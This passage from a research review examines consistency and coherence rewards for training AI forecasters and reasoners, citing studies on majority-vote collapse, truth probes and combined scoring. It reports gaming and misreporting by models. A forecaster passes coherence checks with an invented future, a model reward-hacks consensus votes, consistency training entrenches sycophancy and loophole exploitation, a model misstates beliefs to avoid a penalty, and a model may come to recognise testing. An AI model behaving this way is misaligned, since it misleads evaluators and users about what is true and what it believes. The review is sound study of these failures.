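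Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters mostly affect one problem, while others shift its answers to all problems in the same direction, for example towards a favourite number. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training, so its own answer takes longer to settle. A shared shift grows at the same rate however many problems there are, because all of them can reinforce it. It therefore has more time to grow:

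growth of the shared shift = *e*^(*cN*)

Here *N* is the number of problems, and *c* depends on how strongly the problems are linked and how unsure the model is at the start. A shift that grows 2.7-fold with 100 problems grows about 150-fold with 500.

Ding tested this on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions of which training runs would collapse were right no more often than always predicting a collapse would have been.

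*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained on majority votes that worked through a problem correctly, then gave "0" as its final answer to match the consensus. Rewarding agreement between answers to original and rephrased questions made training more stable.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), all but one of the models eventually had this problem when trained for long on their own majority votes. The exception, a model specialised in maths, stayed stable with majority votes on maths problems but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. Summary statistics can also hide the problem. *TRUER* (2026) found that 82% of the reward errors late in one training run were rewards for wrong answers. The overall accuracy of the rewards still looked high because wrong answers outside the majority correctly received no reward.

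### When wrong votes cancel out

There is also good evidence that majority votes can reasonably substitute for correct answers, at least for a while. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training update combines many problems. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong rewards therefore do serious damage only if they push the model in the same direction.

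To test this, they took one model's answers and reversed some of the correct rewards, either at random or according to answer length. They then compared the direction of the resulting update with the direction correct rewards would have produced. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and negative values mean partly opposite. Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

| Rewards reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
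|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors cancelled out even when nearly a third of the rewards were wrong, but errors that followed a rule did not. Errors in the majority votes behaved like random ones. On all five models tested, the votes pushed each model in the same direction as correct answers did, within the margin of error.

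Training on correct answers still produced a better model. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of single attempts by 24 percentage points, almost as much as the 26 points from training on correct answers. But the accuracy of the majority among 64 attempts rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training mainly made the model give its most common answer more often. Twenty steps are too few to show whether the model would have collapsed later.

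All of these experiments used reasoning problems with definite answers, mostly in maths, and none rewarded a forecaster for coherent probabilities. Forecasting errors may be less likely to cancel out, because one mistaken premise, such as that a recession is coming, can skew hundreds of forecasts in the same direction.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies the negation rule to a model's internal activity instead of its stated answers. The researcher gives the model two versions of a yes–no question, one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no". A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and gives each version a number between 0 and 1. Call these *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Without using any correct answers, the researcher trains the classifier to minimise

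(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term enforces the negation rule. The second is zero only when one of the two numbers is zero, which prevents the classifier from answering 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that a classifier satisfying both would identify what the model represented as true. In their tests, it was slightly more accurate on average than the models' direct answers.

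In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many other features satisfy the same objective. For example, a classifier can use any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words. It outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the classifier gets a perfect score of zero whatever the correct answers are.

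The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, since an irrelevant property may be hard to read from the model's activations. Farquhar's group therefore also ran experiments in which they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each question, and found that the classifier could learn to detect the word instead of the answer. Consistency rules out some classifiers, but it isn't enough to identify the one that tracks the truth.

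### Training can reinforce a consistent fault

Rewarding consistency can strengthen a fault that a model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave each of 108 models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some methods trained the model on answers it had selected or revised itself. Others trained it to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue in the prompt.

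| Fault | Training runs | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples | 160 | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 175 | 63% |
| Relying on irrelevant cues | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Sycophancy is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In this study, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and a sycophantic model would confirm it even though the answer is 6. One method, which matched the model's internal activations with and without the cue, reduced loophole-seeking by 55 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 19 points.

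Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it was already consistent. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the loophole-seeking ones varied widely. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their loophole-seeking answers differed about ten times as much as their sycophantic ones.

A control experiment gives some support to this explanation. Training the models on a single answer of their own, without selection or revision, reduced sycophancy by 0.7 points. Training them on their revised answers instead increased it by 7.8 points. But the control also reduced the two most responsive faults, so much of the improvement there probably came from retraining on the model's own text, not from consistency.

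The results may not apply to ordinary chatbots. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in a base version of Llama 3.1, but had almost no effect on average in the version tuned to follow instructions. Earlier studies had used similar methods to reduce sycophancy in models that usually answered honestly when the prompt contained no misleading cue. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so even without such a cue, their answers often contained the fault the training was supposed to remove.

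### When coherence replaces labels successfully

The strongest case for training on coherence is a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). A scalable version works as follows:

1. A pretrained model labels a set of examples, and the algorithm changes labels that contradict one another. For instance, two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct.
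2. The algorithm divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the others, then uses that copy to relabel the group.
3. It removes any new contradictions, combines the groups, trains the model on the new labels, and repeats the process.

This process keeps labels that the model can predict from the other labels. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones have performed as well as training on correct labels.

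This doesn't contradict Farquhar's proof, because the method relies heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. If the model has read a lot of sound mathematics, "correct" and "incorrect" are probably easier to predict from other examples than arbitrary labels are. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* makes this condition explicit in its main theorem, which is that self-improvement works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well.

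The method should therefore fail where that condition doesn't hold. If a company marks essays by an unusual house rule, a model that has never seen the rule can't infer it from coherence. If a misconception is common in the training text, the labels may be consistent with each other but reflect the misconception. The theory explains the earlier successes but doesn't test them further. A developer would still need some trusted labels to check whether a new task meets the condition.

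### Which defences work?

Keeping the checks secret, or drawing them at random, makes it harder to prepare for particular ones. Paleka and colleagues suggest random sampling as a way to use more checks in training with little extra compute, but they haven't tested it. A forecaster that always says 50% passes seven of their ten rules, so it would pass three randomly chosen rules 29% of the time and five only 8% of the time. Neither method helps against the forecaster with an invented future, which passes every coherence check.

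Both Paleka's group and Andrews propose having a second model write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. This should find weaknesses that a fixed list misses, and the checks can't go out of date. However, rewarding the second model for finding violations also encourages faulty questions, such as negations with the wrong deadline, so it is even more important than usual to verify the questions independently. Neither proposal comes with an experiment.

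The case for testing richer sets of events is stronger, because de Finetti's theorem guarantees that a complete test will find any incoherence in the answers it covers. Simple tests can be too easy. In a study Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods, and its choices scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency with some fixed set of preferences. More goods and more varied budgets make a high score harder to get by accident, but a shopper who spends everything on apples would still score a perfect 1.

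Asking related questions in separate sessions stops a system from seeing one answer and adjusting another to fit, provided the sessions share no memory. The system can still convert every negated question to its positive form. Varying the wording makes this harder, but a system that understands the questions well enough will still manage it. Such a system has learned some logic, which is useful even if it doesn't show whether the system's forecasts are right.

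None of these defences can tell a coherent account of the real world from a coherent fiction, so some outside information is needed. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should train models for self-consistency, but warn that a model may learn to avoid contradictions by giving overcautious, unhelpful answers. They recommend combining the consistency reward with ordinary training objectives, or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour.

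A small amount of outside information can help detect or limit gaming. The forecaster with an invented future has less than a 0.1% chance of being right about all ten of ten independent coin flips. In majority-vote training, Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When training stopped, the model's accuracy was close to its peak on all the other tests. They also stabilised training without adding any correct answers, either by taking majority votes from the original model instead of the one being trained, or by using only the third of the problems on which the model's answers agreed most often.

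## How can accuracy and consistency be used together?

An evaluator can add the two scores together, require a minimum level of consistency, use consistency to break ties in accuracy, or measure consistency without rewarding it. Suppose Eve has a Brier score of 0.18, but her forecasts are inconsistent enough that a trader could make an average guaranteed profit of 0.03 per unit staked against them. Fred has a worse Brier score, 0.20, but his forecasts are perfectly consistent, so which of them ranks higher depends on the method.

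| Method | Winner | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Eve if the weight on profit is below 2/3, Fred if it is above | The evaluator knows how much accuracy is worth giving up for consistency |
| Minimum requirement (profit of at most 0.02) | Fred | Forecasts that miss the requirement are unusable, however accurate |
| Tie-breaker | Eve if there are enough questions to separate their Brier scores, otherwise Fred | The more consistent of two similar forecasters is probably more accurate |
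| Diagnostic only | Eve | Developers will investigate inconsistencies without a reward for fixing them |

### The weighted score

With a weight of *w* on consistency,

combined score = Brier score + *w* × profit

Lower is better. Eve's combined score is 0.18 + 0.03*w* and Fred's is 0.20, so they tie when *w* is 0.02/0.03, or 2/3.

Any particular weight is hard to justify because the profit depends on which events the evaluator asks about. If adding one event raised Eve's profit to 0.04 and left Fred's at zero, their ranking would reverse at a weight of 1/2, even though neither had changed any earlier forecast.

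A weighted score also counts some errors twice, because incoherence already worsens the Brier score. Suppose Eve's profit is 0.03 on every set of questions. Her forecasts can then be made coherent by moving each by at most 0.03, so the guaranteed improvement in her Brier score is at most 0.03², or 0.0009 per question. With a weight of 2/3, the inconsistency penalty is 0.02, more than 20 times as much. Such a large weight makes sense only if inconsistency does other harm or signals errors on unresolved questions.

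### Honest reports from an incoherent forecaster

With a consistency penalty added to a proper score, a forecaster with coherent beliefs still does best by reporting them honestly, because those reports incur no penalty. But a forecaster whose beliefs are incoherent may do better by misreporting them.

Suppose that, when asked separately, a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. If it reports *p* for both, with *p* at least 50%, the guaranteed profit is *p* − 0.5. Judging each question by its own belief about that question, the forecaster expects a combined score of

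(*p* − 0.6)² + 0.24 + *w*(*p* − 0.5)

With a weight of 0.1, this is lowest when it reports 55% for both. With a weight of 0.2 or more, its best report is 50%.

This dishonesty isn't necessarily harmful. Moving both forecasts to 50%, the repair that follows from the dominance theorem, lowers the total squared error whatever happens. Dragonevskiy uses the same theorem to argue that a coherence penalty and the Brier score don't conflict once training has found the best solution. But the change hides what the forecaster believed from the evaluator, and one of the original forecasts may have been right.

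If only one of the two questions will ever resolve, however, the forecaster can report its honest 60% on that question and change the other forecast to 40%, which removes the penalty without affecting its Brier score. In a mix of short-range and long-range questions, a consistency penalty therefore mostly changes the forecasts that nobody can check.

### Minimum requirements, ties and diagnostics

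A minimum consistency requirement is reasonable where inconsistency is itself harmful. A company that let customers bet at its AI forecaster's stated prices could lose money to anyone who found a Dutch book, even if the forecasts were accurate on average. Elsewhere, the requirement may exclude the best forecaster and admit one whose forecasts are consistent but made up. The requirement also needs to specify a fixed prompt. In Andrews and Sarkar's basic test, GPT-OSS-120B would easily meet a limit of 0.01 on the average profit from betting against it, but adding certain irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised that profit about tenfold, to around 0.02.

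The tie-breaker gives accuracy priority. If the standard deviation of the difference between Eve's and Fred's scores is 0.08, their gap of 0.02 isn't statistically significant after 50 questions, so Fred wins on consistency. After 200 questions the gap is significant, so Eve wins on accuracy. In Andrews and Sarkar's data, Brier scores couldn't separate 73 of the 105 pairs of models, so a tie-breaker would have decided most comparisons. As explained earlier, the evidence that consistency predicts accuracy is weakest for such close pairs.

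Tie-breakers can also produce cycles. Suppose the evaluator treats Brier scores within 0.015 of each other as tied, and a third forecaster, Gus, has a Brier score of 0.19 and a profit of 0.02. Gus ties with Eve on accuracy and beats her on consistency. Fred beats Gus in the same way. But Eve beats Fred, because their Brier scores are 0.02 apart. An evaluator can avoid the cycle by first listing everyone tied with the most accurate forecaster, including that forecaster, then choosing the most consistent one on the list. Here the list is Eve and Gus, so Gus wins.

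Using consistency only as a diagnostic requires the weakest assumptions, and it can also reveal faults in the test itself. Dragonevskiy's first measurements had three such faults. The first was the mislabelled answer option described earlier. The second was that a template for the model's reasoning mode used up the first token of the answer, the token the test read. The third was that answers in a numbered-choice format barely correlated with answers to the same questions in other formats. A filter for invalid answers missed all three, but large guaranteed profits between formats exposed them.

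A model is also less likely to game consistency checks that don't affect its reward. This protection is incomplete because a developer who picks the most consistent of several versions is rewarding consistency, even without training on it.

### Combined training objectives

Pres and colleagues describe training versions of the first two methods. The developer defines a consistency function that might, for example, give 0 to a consistent pair of answers and −1 to an inconsistent one. Training can then take either of these forms:

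- **Hard constraint:** maximise accuracy, considering only models that satisfy the consistency condition.
- **Soft constraint:** maximise accuracy + *λ* × consistency, where *λ* is the weight.

"Accuracy" here means any ordinary training objective, such as reproducing correct answers. A third form finds the nearest set of consistent answers and trains the model towards it, much like consistency repair. The researchers keep the accuracy term in all three forms "to prevent trivial solutions", such as a forecaster that gives the same answer to everything.

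One objection to rewarding consistency is that the developer still has to specify what counts as consistent, which may be as hard as specifying good behaviour. Proponents reply that recognising a contradiction is usually easier than writing a good answer, and that language models can do the checking. This is convincing for questions about an event and its negation, but less so for questions with subtly different deadlines, which have already caused problems in consistency tests.

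Another objection is that consistency training could make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility. Pres and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows when this happens, but argue that some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if it makes a model easier to audit. A third objection is that larger models have often made hand-designed structure unnecessary. They reply that their method constrains a model's behaviour and does not change its architecture.

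They also discuss the concern that a model under strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. They think models that reliably describe their own behaviour will probably be easier to oversee, but they still recommend separate tests for deception. Their paper is a position paper, so it supports these replies with arguments, not experimental results.

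Andrews also proposes using coherence penalties alongside other training signals, for "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective". Regularization means adding a term that discourages unwanted solutions. His main addition is to use the guaranteed profit from the linear program as the consistency condition, so developers don't have to pick particular rules. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that this profit might also be a less noisy reward than another trained model's judgment, but they haven't tested this.

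### Does training on outcomes improve consistency by itself?

It can, but the evidence is mixed. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Qwen3-8B trained on about 52,000 open-ended questions written from news articles and 2,000 yes–no questions from Metaculus, with no reward for consistency. Its average guaranteed profit still fell by about 15%, but the frequentist measure improved by only 4%. (The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, which don't match its detailed results.)

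Violations of the limits on "A and B" fell by 75% and violations of the consequence rule by 67%, but violations of the negation rule rose. One possible cause of this rise is a general shift towards lower probabilities, which *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* found in other models after training on outcomes. If a model lowers its forecasts for both an event and its negation, they can add up to well below 100%.

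The Qwen3-8B study also shows that a second reward can help without encouraging a model to misstate its confidence. The researchers first used a reward based on the Brier score, under which an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding one point for a correct answer raised the expected reward for such a guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Stating confidence honestly still has the highest expected reward, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. A consistency penalty can distort the stated probabilities because it is calculated from them.

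### What have consistency rewards achieved?

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose extra rewards for AI forecasters but don't test them. They worry that a model can earn a good reward on a yes–no question with a lucky extreme guess, so they would also reward it for its reasoning, as judged by another model, and for its forecasts on related questions. For an election, a related question might be whether a candidate will lead the October polls. Since many such questions resolve, the reward for these forecasts would measure accuracy on related events more than coherence.

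Dragonevskiy has tested a coherence penalty, though on simple facts instead of forecasts. In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions correctly, with or without a penalty equal to the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting the model's inconsistencies. The penalty cut the median profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003, but accuracy on new facts fell from 86% to 79%. Two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed, doing no better than chance on questions that required linking several facts.

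The second experiment added a Brier score on statements whose truth was known. A later experiment removed the penalty but kept the Brier score, to show which had caused the improvement.

| Training objective | Median profit on negations | Mean profit between question formats |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Correct answers and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Correct answers, Brier score and coherence penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

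The Brier score alone reduced incoherence on negations, but only the penalty made answers more consistent between formats. With all three terms, accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training on correct answers alone, and eight of the ten runs were stable. The same settings worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter model. Incoherence still decreased, but one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. A developer would therefore have to retune the weights for each model, using questions with known answers.

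Consistency rewards have also worked without an accuracy term when models already knew a lot. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Mirroring the image should reverse the answer to that question, so they rewarded the model when its answer reversed. On four kinds of spatial question, this training was nearly as effective as training on correct answers.

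The method also reduces the reward for guessing. The model answers each version of a question several times, and the algorithm pairs the answers so that as few pairs as possible are consistent. With eight answers to each version, a model that guesses would get only about 20% of the maximum reward, compared with half under random pairing. However, a model that always confused left with right would still get the full reward. The method relies on the model being right more often than wrong at the start, which is much harder to assume for questions about the distant future than for questions about objects in a picture.

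Other systems give accuracy more weight. *Weather-R1* (2026) trains a model on meteorology questions with weights of 0.6 for a correct answer, 0.3 for reasoning that supports the answer, and 0.1 for the right format. If each part is all or nothing, a correct answer with contradictory reasoning gets 0.7 and a wrong answer with consistent reasoning gets 0.4. The researchers chose the weights by experiment. For AI judges, *FairJudge* (2026) uses a "Consistency Reward" that gives two points when the judge's choice between two answers matches the trusted scores for those answers, so this part of the reward measures accuracy despite its name.

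Nobody appears to have compared AI forecasters trained on real outcomes with and without a coherence penalty. That experiment would show much more directly whether the penalty improves forecasting.

### From short-range results to long-range trust

Short-range questions can help evaluators check long-range forecasts if the two are logically connected. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that treaty talks will begin by 2028. It puts the chance of a treaty by 2040 at 50% if talks begin by then and 10% if they don't. Its overall forecast for a treaty by 2040 should then be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. If it says 45%, an evaluator can see today that its forecasts are inconsistent. By 2028, the evaluator can also check its accuracy on many similar questions about whether talks will begin.

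But the 50% and the 10% are still untested. If the right figures are 80% and 40%, the right forecast for a treaty is 56%, and the forecaster's 26% is far too low even though it is coherent and based on an accurate short-range forecast.

When an outcome isn't available, later forecasts can partly replace it. Lee and colleagues suggest training a model towards a later market price or a later model forecast. An evaluator could also score today's forecast against one made in 2028, using the same squared penalty as in reciprocal scoring. The best-scoring report is the expected value of the later forecast. If the later forecasts are accurate, the martingale property means this is also the right forecast today. If they are all 10 points too high, the best-scoring forecast today is 10 points too high as well. The later forecasts should come from a different system, since a forecaster scored against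 itself could get a perfect score by never changing its forecast.

Small errors in short-range forecasts can also grow over longer horizons. Suppose a type of disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, but a forecaster thinks the chance is 3%. Over 30 years, the correct probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, but the forecaster gives 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 60%. Its forecasts are coherent at every horizon. On one-year questions, its expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than that of a forecaster who knows the correct probability, and telling the two apart by their Brier scores would take about 3,700 independent questions. Checking calibration directly would still take several hundred.

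The world may also change in ways that a short test period doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic questions during a boom may do badly in a recession. Its forecasts could still be consistent with one another. Forecasts also don't necessarily keep getting less coherent as they look further ahead. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the ten-year forecasts were about as coherent as the two-year ones.

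An evaluator can record consistency scores now and check how well they predict accuracy after one month, one year and three years. If the link weakens as the horizon grows, there is little reason to rely on it at thirty years. If it stays strong, there is more reason to rely on it, but the evaluator is still extrapolating from three years to thirty.
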